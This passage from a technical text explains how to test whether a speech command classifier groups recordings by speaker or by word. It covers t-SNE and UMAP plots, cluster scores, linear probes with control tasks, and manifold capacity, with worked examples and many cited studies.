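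A published plot should name the layer it shows, because the expected grouping changes with depth. In early layers, which stay close to the spectrogram, one person's clips will often group together. In the last hidden layer of an accurate classifier, clips of different words should be easy to tell apart, so speaker groups are more surprising. Plotting test speakers and training speakers separately also helps. If only the training speakers form tight groups, the network may have learned speaker-specific rules.

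The plot is ambiguous when some speakers don't say every command. In the extreme case, speaker A says only "yes" and speaker B says only "no", so the two copies look identical and the groups could be either voices or words. The table in the first section is a milder case, where speaker A has 18 "yes" clips and 2 "no" clips and speaker B has the reverse. Even if a network ignored the voice completely and sorted the 40 clips by word alone, 90 per cent of the dots in each group would come from one person, and the copy coloured by speaker would appear to show speaker clusters.

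Repeated takes of a word by the same speaker can also mislead. Two takes of "yes" by one person will probably land side by side, which looks like grouping by command when the plot is labeled by command and like grouping by speaker when it is labeled by speaker. Using one clip per speaker and word avoids this, but it still can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the microphone.

### How t-SNE and UMAP arrange the dots

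The usual projection method is t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For clip i with vector xᵢ, the probability of picking clip j as a neighbour is

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every clip except i. The probability falls with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ, and the algorithm adjusts this width for each clip until the clip's perplexity reaches a number that the user has chosen. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities, in bits, and it works as a rough count of neighbours. A clip that spreads its probability evenly over ten others has a perplexity of 10.

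The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that each pair of clips has a single value, pᵢⱼ = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n, where n is the number of clips. Next it gives every clip a starting position yᵢ on the page, often at random, and computes a second set of probabilities from the distances between the dots:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve falls more slowly than a bell curve at long distances. The slower fall keeps moderately distant clips from crowding together on the page, which has far less room around each dot than a space with hundreds of dimensions.

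Finally, the algorithm moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log (pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each step pulls two dots together if their pᵢⱼ is larger than their qᵢⱼ and pushes them apart if it is smaller. Because pᵢⱼ multiplies each term of the loss, plotting two close neighbours far apart raises the loss a lot, while plotting two distant clips at the wrong distance barely affects it.

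UMAP, a method from 2018, also mainly preserves which clips are close to each other. It links each clip to its k nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then arranges the dots so that their distances on the page imply similar link weights. The user chooses k, which plays much the same role as perplexity.

### What not to read into the picture

Both methods mostly preserve neighbour relationships, so the large-scale layout of a plot can be close to meaningless. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on artificial data of known shape. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE plotted them at about the same size, because it sets the width σᵢ separately for each point and so expands dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. A speaker whose dots form a small, tight blob may therefore be no more consistent than other speakers.

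Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points each so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. A t-SNE plot is therefore not enough to conclude that a network represents "three" as closer to "tree" than to "stop", or that two speakers have similar voices.

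Low perplexity can also produce clusters that aren't in the data. In the same tests, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions formed pronounced clumps at a perplexity of 2. The plot can also change with the random start. Five runs on points along a knotted loop gave several different shapes at a perplexity of 2, although at 50 all five looked the same. Pinched shapes usually mean that the algorithm stopped too early.

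Perplexity matters even more when the question is whether clips group by speaker or by command. In the 200-clip design, each clip shares its speaker with 9 others and its command with 19. A perplexity of 30, a common setting, makes each clip spread its probability well beyond both groups, while a perplexity of 5 allows most of that probability to fall on clips from the same speaker. The plot could therefore switch between grouping by speaker and grouping by command without any change in the network. Drawing the plot at several perplexities and with several random seeds shows which groups persist, and only those are worth believing.

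Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used plots of this kind, 75 of them with t-SNE and 31 with UMAP. More than 40 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging how well labelled classes separate, because both tend to exaggerate the separation. Plots are usually coloured by command to judge this separation, and for that they recommend older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA). PCA plots the vectors along the directions in which they vary most, so it distorts distances less.

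### Scores that don't depend on the picture

The safest check is to measure the grouping in the original vectors, before any projection. The silhouette score compares distances within and between groups. For each clip, let a be the average distance to the other clips with the same label, and b the average distance to the clips of whichever other label is closest. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

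and the score for the whole set is the average over clips. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when clips lie closer to their own group. One can compute it once with speaker labels and once with command labels, but the two values are not quite comparable if there are more speakers than commands. With more groups to choose from, the closest other group tends to be closer, which lowers b.

Two other scores require a clustering algorithm first, usually k-means, which places k centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Normalised mutual information (NMI) then measures how much the clusters reveal about the labels:

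NMI = 2 × I(clusters; labels) / [H(clusters) + H(labels)]

Here I is the mutual information from the first section, and H is the entropy, the uncertainty about a clip's cluster or label before anything else is known. NMI runs from 0 to 1, but like mutual information, it is biased upward in tables with few clips per cell. It also doesn't correct for an unbalanced sample. In the 18-and-2 table, clusters that matched the words perfectly would still have an NMI of 0.53 with the speakers.

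The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of clips and counts how often the clusters and the labels agree that two clips belong together or apart. It corrects the count for chance:

ARI = (agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and random clusters average 0.

The simplest score is the share of each clip's k nearest neighbours that have the same label, calculated separately for speaker and command. In the 200-clip design, a random neighbour has the same speaker 4.5 per cent of the time and the same command 9.5 per cent of the time, so each share needs comparing with its own chance level. *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score, mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks recordings of the same word ahead of all others. On clear recordings of read English, wav2vec 2.0 scored 44.81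 per cent and a newer self-supervised model, data2vec 2.0, scored 69.38 per cent, although both had trained on the same 960 hours of speech.

### Four clips that cluster by speaker

A small example shows how little we can learn about a classifier's decisions from these scores. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per clip, x and y. Speaker A's "yes" is at (0, 0) and "no" at (1, 0). Speaker B's "yes" is at (0, 3) and "no" at (1, 3).

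Speaker A's "yes" is 1 away from A's other clip, and 3 and √10 away from speaker B's clips, an average of 3.08. Its silhouette by speaker is (3.08 − 1) / 3.08, or about 0.68. By command, it is 3 away from the other "yes", and 1 and √10 away from the two "no" clips, an average of 2.08, so its silhouette is (2.08 − 3) / 3, or about −0.31. The other three clips have the same values by symmetry. K-means with two clusters puts each speaker in a separate cluster.

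| Score | By speaker | By command |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.68 | −0.31 |
| NMI | 1 | 0 |
| ARI | 1 | −0.5 |
| Nearest neighbours with the same label | 100% | 0% |

On every score, the clips group by speaker and not by command. A t-SNE plot would probably look the same, since with σ set to 1, A's "yes" gives A's "no" 97 per cent of its neighbour probability. Yet the line x = 0.5 separates the two commands perfectly, so a linear probe could read them out without error. The classifier could too. If its output layer computes

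score("yes") − score("no") = 5 − 10x

the difference is 5 for both "yes" clips and −5 for both "no" clips. The speaker's position on the y axis has no effect at all, so clustering by speaker doesn't prove that a network confuses commands.

It does not rule out confusion either. Suppose another network produces the same four vectors but has an output layer that computes 5 − 10x − 4y, perhaps because most training clips in voices like B's were "no". B's "yes" now gets 5 − 12 = −7, and the network answers "no" with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The plots and all eight scores don't depend on the output weights, so they are identical for the two networks.

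The scores also depend on the scale of each axis, which can change without affecting the network's answers. Multiplying every x by ten changes the silhouettes to 0.71 by command and −0.33 by speaker, but the first network gives exactly the same answers if its output weight on x shrinks from −10 to −1. PCA also depends on scale, because it follows the largest variation. In the original example, its first direction is the y axis, and a plot along that axis alone would put each speaker's "yes" and "no" on top of each other. With hundreds of dimensions, the directions that matter for the commands may not be among the two that PCA plots.

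Real speech vectors can behave in a similar way. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) used 81 words in 14 groups of similar-sounding words, such as "handshake", "handbrake" and "handbook". A single speaker recorded all the words, so differences between voices could not affect the result. The groups clustered only weakly in the full 768-dimensional vectors of wav2vec 2.0, and PCA did not help. They became clearly distinct when the researchers used the group labels to find the eight directions that separate them best. With only 81 vectors in 768 dimensions, such a search can partly separate even arbitrary groups, so some of the improvement may be an artefact.

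A factor can also affect the vectors even when its score is near zero. In *Robust Speaker Recognition Using Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, Peri, Pal and colleagues (2019) clustered x-vectors, which are vectors from a network trained to recognise speakers. The clusters had an NMI of 87.9 per cent with the speaker but only 1.0 per cent with the position of the microphone. On another part of the same corpus, however, the error rate in verifying speakers from x-vectors rose from 4.17 per cent with near microphones to 14.97 per cent with far ones. The microphone's position evidently affected the vectors without sorting them into groups.

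Peri and colleagues also trained a smaller vector to hold everything except the speaker's identity, but its NMI with the speaker was still 65.1 per cent. With 200 speakers, 200 clusters and 15,904 clips, random clusters would score roughly 20 per cent, so chance explains only part of that figure. The training had therefore removed only some of the speaker information.

### Command recordings

Researchers have applied clustering to Speech Commands mainly to test new training methods rather than to look for confounds. In *Multiview Shared Subspace Learning Across Speakers and Speech Commands*, Somandepalli, Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained one representation on what different speakers' recordings of the same word have in common, and another on what one speaker's recordings of different words have in common. They found that the first distinguishes commands and the second distinguishes speakers,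 so the grouping in a plot depends heavily on the training objective. *Command Invariant Speaker Representations*, a t-SNE map from the same laboratory, USC SAIL, displays speaker vectors from a model trained without 15 of the words and 146 of the speakers. Visitors can click on the map to hear the audio. Soomro and colleagues' 2019 study of a command classifier also includes a t-SNE figure.

A follow-up, *Generalized Multi-view Shared Subspace Learning using View Bootstrapping* (Somandepalli and Narayanan, 2020), clustered clips of words and speakers that were not in the model's training data. In each of three rounds, the model trained on 20 words from 1,000 speakers, then produced 64-number vectors for the other 10 words from the remaining 868 speakers. K-means sorted the vectors into ten clusters, and the study paired each cluster with a word so that as many clips as possible matched.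 Words with more speakers did not cluster noticeably better (rank correlation 0.12). Somandepalli and Narayanan caution that some words may need more speakers than others, because they sound like another word or have several pronunciations. They scored the clusters against words only, so the scores don't measure how strongly the vectors also grouped by speaker.

### When speaker clusters disperse

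*Speaker-Independent Dysarthria Severity Classification using Self-Supervised Transformers and Multi-Task Learning* (Stumpf, Kadirvelu and colleagues, 2024) used the two colourings to judge an attempt to remove speaker effects. The study fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to sort recordings of single words into four levels of severity of dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor control of the speech muscles. Unlike a command classifier, the model predicts how impaired the speaker is, not which word they said.

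The corpus has only 15 speakers with dysarthria, and the fine-tuned model tended to learn to identify them. To counter this, Stumpf and colleagues added a penalty based on three clips: word A from speaker X, word B from the same speaker, and word B from a speaker Y with the same severity. The penalty pushes X's two clips apart and pulls Y's clip towards X's word A, until Y's clip is slightly closer to it than X's word B is. This is meant to make the distance between clips at the same level of severity depend on the words and not on whether one person said both. The formula printed in the paper swaps the two distances and would tighten the speaker clusters, so the code presumably followed the description in the text.

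In t-SNE plots at a perplexity of 30, the ordinary model's vectors formed distinct clusters by speaker, and high-severity clips were often close to lower-severity ones. With the penalty, the speaker clusters were more dispersed and the severity levels were roughly in order. Average accuracy on held-out speakers rose from 64.81 to 70.48 per cent. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that the penalty kept the model from relying on speaker-specific cues.

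The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion. Three speakers gained between 26 and 36 points each, together more than the net gain across all 15. Five speakers did worse with the penalty, including one who fell from 89.46 to 77.00 per cent. The penalty also trained the model to tell words apart, which may have helped by itself.

The plots can't separate severity from speaker identity either, because each person has only one level of severity. This makes the balanced design described above impossible, and every speaker cluster is a single colour in the severity plot. The study also gives no cluster scores computed from the original vectors, and a looser spread in a t-SNE plot may not mean that the vectors themselves are more spread out.

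### Scoring speaker clusters layer by layer

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025) computed scores at every layer of wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual version XLS-R, and OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, and compared the three models. None of these is a command classifier, but developers can build one on top of such a model, as Baranger and Maison did with HuBERT. They then have to choose which layer to use.

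Stuhlmann and Saxer used 50 recordings from each of 50 Common Voice speakers. For each of 24 layers, they averaged the vectors over time, ran k-means and used ARI and NMI to measure how closely the clusters matched the speakers. In wav2vec 2.0, both scores peaked at layer 8 and then declined steadily. In XLS-R, they peaked around layers 3 and 4 and dropped steeply after layer 21. In Whisper, they rose until layer 7 and then levelled off. The t-SNE plots of ten speakers mostly agreed with these scores. For wav2vec 2.0, they showed distinct speaker clusters at layer 5 and thoroughly mixed speakers at layer 24.

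After wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned to identify a different set of 110 speakers, the silhouette score was highest at layer 24, but ARI and NMI fell in the later layers and the plots showed more overlap. This is probably because the silhouette was computed on the k-means clusters rather than the true speaker groups. If so, a high value means only that the vectors form compact groups, which may not match the speakers.

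These results are at most weak evidence about which layer to choose for a command classifier. The recordings are in five languages, so if each person spoke only one, some of the grouping by speaker may be grouping by language. The recordings also have no command labels, and a layer where speakers cluster tightly might still separate "yes" from "no" perfectly, as the four-clip layer does.

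## Training probes to read out speaker and command

The cluster scores did not reveal the command in the four-clip example because they weighted both numbers in each vector equally. A trained probe avoids this problem by learning which numbers to use.

### How a linear probe works

A researcher first freezes the command classifier's weights and runs every clip through it. The researcher then usually averages a layer's frames, which are vectors for short stretches of time, into a single vector v. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) does this for speaker probes but classifies speech sounds one frame at a time. Averaging keeps whatever stays the same during a clip, such as the voice, and blurs the order of the sounds. In an early layer, the averages for "stop" and "pots" could be very similar, so a poor result from a command probe there doesn't prove that the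 layer has lost the information that identifies the word.

The probe turns v into a probability for each possible answer k, which is a speaker in one probe and a command in the other:

P(k | v) = exp(aₖ · v + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ · v + bⱼ)

Each possible answer has its own list of weights, aₖ, and a constant, bₖ. Training adjusts only these, to make the right answers more probable on the training clips. The probe's score is its accuracy on clips held out from training. Fitting a new probe at each layer shows where the speaker or the command is easiest to read. The probe uses the same formula as the classifier's output layer, so a command probe on the last hidden layer should be about as accurate as the classifier.

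With 20 speakers and 10 commands in equal numbers, a probe has to beat the accuracy of random guessing, which is 5 per cent for speakers and 10 per cent for commands. If the numbers are unequal, always giving the most common answer is more accurate than random guessing, so the probe has to beat that instead. On a small test set, the probe also has to win by a margin, because random guesses can score well by chance. With 40 test clips, at least five random guesses of the speaker, or 12.5 per cent, will be correct in about one test out of twenty.

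An untrained network is a more demanding baseline than chance, because even random weights preserve much of the information in the spectrogram, including the voice. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), speaker probes did worse on the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec than on randomly initialised models. A speaker probe can therefore beat chance on a layer even when training has made the speaker harder to identify from it.

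The two probes' accuracies are not comparable. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, identified the speaker from wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. As they point out, this doesn't mean the speaker has more influence on the vectors. The two tasks have different numbers of possible answers and differ in difficulty.

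### Which clips to hold out

The command probe needs to be tested on speakers who aren't in its training data, because speaker leakage can otherwise inflate its accuracy, just as it can a classifier's. The speaker probe needs to be tested on new words. Otherwise it can match repeated takes of the same word without having learned anything about the voice that holds across words.

In the 200-clip design from the previous section, one can train the command probe on 16 speakers and test it on the other four, and train the speaker probe on eight commands and test it on the other two. Each split has 160 training clips and 40 test clips, and rotating the held-out speakers or commands tests every clip once per probe. Accuracy on the training clips is uninformative here because, if v has 256 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit 160 clips perfectly, even with random labels.

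*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) used the same speakers to train and test its probes for speech sounds, partly because earlier work had found very similar accuracies whether or not the test speakers were new. There is less reason to expect similar accuracies with only 16 training speakers, since a rule for one voice then covers a larger share of the data.

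Holding out words also keeps a correlation between speaker and command from inflating the speaker probe's accuracy. In the 18-and-2 table from the first section, a probe that uses only the word identifies the speaker correctly 90 per cent of the time. A probe trained only on "yes" clips and tested on "no" clips can't use the word to identify the speaker.

Neither split separates the voice from the microphone. In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) probed four networks for whether a recording came from satellite television, high-quality video or the telephone. The probes were right on 86 to 97 per cent of recordings, compared with 32 per cent from always guessing the most common source, and the information was present at every layer. A speaker probe on Speech Commands could succeed partly by recognising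 the recording conditions.

### Control tasks

Good accuracy on held-out clips can still come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model ELMo. A probe that can recognise the word "dog" may simply have memorised that "dog" is a noun. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

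selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points, but it made the probe much better at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

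*Probing via Prompting* (2022) responds to this method. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. If that were true, the probe should learn the tags from any representation, but it needs one that lets it tell the words apart. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity, arguing that a method that ignores this trade-off is easy to game. Selectivity remains in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy.

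Control tasks need adapting for speakers because speaker IDs are already arbitrary labels. Randomly swapping the IDs of 20 speakers leaves the probe with the same task, so its selectivity would be zero however well the layer encodes the voice. Giving each speaker one random label works better as a control for a trait such as sex or accent. The probe can predict that label on new clips from the same speakers only by recognising them, so a high score means it may be identifying the real trait that way too.

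A command probe may predict the command from the speaker's identity instead of the spoken word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, had a similar problem, because its probes could use a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning to predict whether the state would lead to the right answer. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The equivalent control for a command probe shuffles the labels among each speaker's own clips. In the 18-and-2 table, a probe that uses only the speaker's identity would still score about 90 per cent on the shuffled labels, so a score of 95 per cent on the real labels would be hard to interpret. If each speaker's clips were divided equally among the commands, the control score on held-out clips should fall to chance.

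Chowdhury and colleagues used a simpler control, in which each recording gets a random label. No probe can predict such labels for new recordings, so the control score should be close to chance, which is about 50 per cent for the speaker's sex. But subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 25.6 to 55.4 per cent for the four networks. The lowest scores suggest an error in the control or an unusual way of scoring it.

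### Probes on voice commands

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, probed for speaker traits in recordings of people giving commands to home devices. One corpus, from the audio company Sonos, has about 170,000 recordings by 1,038 people, with labels for sex, age and dialect. The other, Meta's Fair-speech, has 26,500 recordings by 593 people and adds labels for ethnicity, socio-economic background and whether the person is a native speaker. Fair-speech has no speaker IDs, so Herron and colleagues grouped people with the same combination of traits and put each of the 146 groups entirely in either the training or the test data. This ensured that no speaker appeared in both.

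Herron and colleagues probed two versions of wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of WavLM, another self-supervised speech model. They tested the models after pre-training alone and after further training to transcribe speech or identify speakers. The further training used read sentences from Common Voice, and none of the models was a command classifier.

The first linear probes did far better on training speakers than on new ones, because they had learned which traits belonged to which people. The larger models produce 1,024 numbers per frame. A linear probe with that many inputs can generally fit any labelling of up to 1,025 speakers when each is represented by one average vector, so it could memorise the dialect of nearly everyone in the Sonos training set.

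To prevent this, Herron and colleagues split the probe into two steps. The first compresses v into five numbers, and the second predicts the trait from those five. A separate classifier tries to identify the speaker from the same five numbers. Gradient reversal reverses the classifier's gradient before it reaches the compression step, which trains that step to make the speaker harder to identify. All the steps are linear, so the combined trait probe is still linear.

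The compression to five numbers probably contributed little by itself. A linear probe with K possible answers depends on at most K − 1 directions in v, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Five numbers are therefore enough to reproduce any linear probe with up to six answers, which includes the probes for sex, age, native status and socio-economic background. Only the probes for dialect, with eight classes, and ethnicity, with seven, lose flexibility. If the repair worked for the other traits, gradient reversal is probably the reason. Herron and colleagues also report similar results with 10 and 50 numbers.

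The repaired probes detected most traits above chance in every model, though less well in Fair-speech. They detected ethnicity weakly in some models and not at all in others, and they did not detect socio-economic background consistently. They identified the speaker almost perfectly, even with more than 1,000 possible speakers, and sex was the only trait they detected with nearly that accuracy.

The contrast arises because a speaker-identification probe only has to recognize people in its training data, while a trait probe has to work on new speakers. Looking up a speaker's dialect from their identity works only for people the probe was trained to identify. Traits are therefore more relevant to confounding in ordinary use, where most voices are new and only shared properties, such as high pitch or an accent, can mislead a command classifier.

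Probes worked best when the whole recording was averaged, but they detected most traits much better from an average of the first 50 frames, about one second of sound, than from an average of the last 50. Herron and colleagues suggest that the wake phrase at the start may help because different people say the same words there. If so, probes should detect speaker traits more easily when everyone says the same word, which is another reason to test them on new words.

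### What changes from layer to layer

Training for transcription made sex and age much harder to detect in the later layers, but dialect, ethnicity and native status remained about as detectable as before. Training to identify speakers kept sex and age detectable through the later layers and did not make the other three traits easier to detect. Herron and colleagues' explanation is that sex and age mostly change the sound of the voice, which a transcriber can discard, while dialect and native status also affect pronunciation and pauses.

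A command classifier might similarly keep accent information because it helps to interpret the vowels. A probe can't distinguish this sensible calibration, described in the first section, from a learned link between accents and commands.

In some of the transcription models, Herron and colleagues also attached a speaker classifier with gradient reversal to a late layer during training. Sex and age then became even harder to detect in the later layers, but the other traits were about as easy to detect as before. A method that targets speaker identity may leave most information about accent in the model.

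*To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (2018) had already concluded that ordinary transcription training makes a speech recogniser's internal vectors less dependent on the speaker. It trained speaker classifiers on vectors taken after 2, 8 and 15 convolutional layers. The recogniser learned from transcribed speech, unlike today's self-supervised models.

Results for wav2vec 2.0 before further training are less consistent. The 2024 orthogonality study found the speaker especially hard to read in the late layers, but Shen and colleagues found that speaker accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose towards the later ones. The two studies used different data and methods. Shen and colleagues took up to 15 frames per recording and split the data at random within each speaker. If frames from one recording were on both sides of the split, the probe could have recognised the recording rather than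 the speaker, particularly in late layers, where each frame's vector draws on much of the surrounding sound.

Model size may also affect which layers encode the speaker. Across 11 self-supervised speech models, early layers mainly encode basic acoustics and middle layers encode more abstract traits, several of them better than vectors from networks built to recognise speakers. In the larger models, the speaker becomes easier to identify again in the deep layers, so an engineer who builds a command classifier on the final layer can't assume that it contains only words.

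### Probes on command classifiers

No published study appears to have probed an ordinary Speech Commands classifier for speaker identity layer by layer. The closest is *A Multi-tasking Model of Speaker-Keyword Classification for Keeping Human in the Loop* (2022), which describes a network for drone inspection that recognises the keyword and the person saying it. The network computes one vector for the speaker and another for the keyword. The paper checks that the keyword vector is free of speaker information by feeding it into the speaker classifier.

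This check is weaker than a probe because the speaker classifier was trained on the speaker vector. If the keyword vector held the same information with its numbers in a different order, the classifier would probably fail. A fair test would be to train a new speaker classifier on the keyword vectors.

Comparing vectors without training a probe can miss information in the same way. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker by measuring the angle between their vectors. Only the network trained on speaker recognition did well, and they concluded that the other networks had learned speaker-invariant representations. A trained probe might have identified the speaker from a few directions that barely affect the angle.

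### Information that the classifier doesn't use

Even a perfect speaker probe shows only that the speaker can be read from a layer, not that the classifier uses it. In the four-clip layer, for example, a probe can identify the speaker from y without error whether the output layer gives y a weight of −4 or 0. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated with text that trained networks often keep information they don't need.

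In one study, researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe then read the tense of new sentences from the frozen networks. For one design, it was right on 82.79 per cent of them, compared with 82.93 per cent for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

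Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors that Ravichander and colleagues used. When the word vectors started from random values, the two accuracies fell to 63.07 and 63.75 per cent, still above chance and nearly equal. A command classifier built on HuBERT could inherit speaker information from pre-training in much the same way. The equivalent experiment would be to train a classifier only on women's voices and then probe it for the speaker's sex.

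In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of their artificial strings. The letter had nothing to do with the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this information without losing accuracy on the task. Very small command classifiers may therefore hold less unused speaker information than large pre-trained models.

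Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They erased information from the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85.12 per cent accuracy, but erasing that information slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. Erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered it from 94.12 to 61.92 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65 per cent.

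Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of erasure, but six are too few to rule one out, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The result for phrases also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict. It could in these tests, but when the word was hidden, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.89 per cent. Even if there is a correlation, a single property that a probe can read but the model doesn't use is enough to justify separating presence from use.

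Shen and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction to address the limits of ordinary probes. Their encoding probe reconstructs a layer's vectors from known features of the recording, including its acoustics, speech sounds and speaker. To measure how much of the variation only one set of features explains, they removed that set and refit the probe. In the late layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for transcription, an ordinary probe identified the speaker above chance, but the speaker labels explained very little of the variation. In a version trained to identify speakers, the labels explained nearly all of the variation.

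The speaker labels' contribution in the transcription model may be small partly because they overlap with the acoustic features. Those features include pitch and resonances, so the encoding probe still has much of the information about the voice after the speaker labels are removed. Even a correct estimate would describe the vectors, not the decisions, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A direction along which the vectors vary little can still determine whether the output is "yes" or "no" if its output weights are large.

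Failing to find the speaker can be more informative than finding it, as Ravichander and colleagues point out. If no linear probe can identify the speaker from the last hidden layer among clips of the same command, the average vector in that layer must be about the same for every speaker. The average score for each command must also be about the same, because the scores are weighted sums of the vector's entries. The argument is weaker for earlier layers, because later layers could extract speaker information that a linear probe misses. At any layer, a failed probe is weak evidence if there were few test clips.

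If the probe succeeds on the last hidden layer, the average effect on the scores can be calculated from that layer's vectors. For clips of one word, the calculation takes the difference between two speakers' average vectors, multiplies each entry by its "yes" weight minus its "no" weight, and adds up the results. In the four-clip example, moving from speaker A to speaker B changes the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores by 0 in the first network and by −12 in the second. Comparing the speakers' average score gaps directly gives the same figure, so this test doesn't need a probe. The test can't distinguish a confound from a real difference in pronunciation.

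Comparing probes on two classifiers can show the effect of their training data. Chowdhury and colleagues trained one Arabic dialect classifier with the original proportions of men and women in each dialect and another with balanced proportions. The speaker's sex was harder to read from the upper layers of the balanced classifier, which suggests that the imbalance had led the other one to keep that information. The same comparison could be made between a command classifier and a version retrained with balanced low and high voices, as suggested in the section on new speakers. If pitch were easier to read from the original, the likely cause would be the correlation between pitch and command in its training data. However, only a change in the classifier's answers would show that it relied on pitch.

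## Measuring how word groups and speaker groups separate across layers

A probe can be equally accurate at several layers even when the labels are much easier to read from one of them. In the four-clip example, linear probes identify both the word and the speaker without error, although the speakers are three times as far apart as the words. Manifold capacity measures such differences by finding the smallest number of features a linear readout needs.

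### Counting groups per feature

In this line of research, a manifold is the set of latent vectors that belong to one category. The manifold for "yes" contains the vectors for every utterance of "yes" by any speaker, and a speaker's manifold contains the vectors for every word that person said. Researchers have a limited number of clips, so in practice they work with a sample of points from each manifold.

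To measure the capacity of 50 word groups, a researcher labels each word +1 or −1 at random, so that every clip of "yes" gets the same label. The next step is to check whether a flat boundary can put all the +1 clips on one side and all the −1 clips on the other. With many features, almost every random labelling passes this test, and with few features almost none does. The researcher shrinks the vectors by replacing their entries with a smaller number of random weighted sums, and searches for the number of features, N, at which half of the labellings pass. For P groups,

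capacity = P / N

If 50 words reach this point at 200 features, their capacity is 50/200 = 0.25. A higher capacity means the groups are easier to separate.

Capacity ranges from a floor of 2/M, where M is the number of clips per group, to a ceiling of 2. N features can separate half of all random labellings of 2N unrelated points, according to a result from 1965. If all clips of the same word produced the same vector, each group would be a single point and the capacity would be 2. If the clips of a word had nothing in common, 50 groups of 50 clips would behave like 2,500 unrelated points. These would need 1,250 features, so the capacity would be 50/1,250 = 0.04. Many results are given as multiples of the floor.

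In the four-clip layer, a single random weighted sum of x and y separates the two speakers about 80 per cent of the time and the two words only about 20 per cent of the time. The speakers are therefore easier to separate than the words, as the cluster scores also suggested. Like those scores, capacity doesn't depend on the output weights.

*Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) extended the theory from single points to groups, but it does not address how well a boundary found from a limited sample works on new examples. A network with speaker-specific rules could have a high word capacity on its training voices and a low one on others, so it is best to measure capacity on new speakers, as with command probes.

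### Radius, dimension and centre correlation

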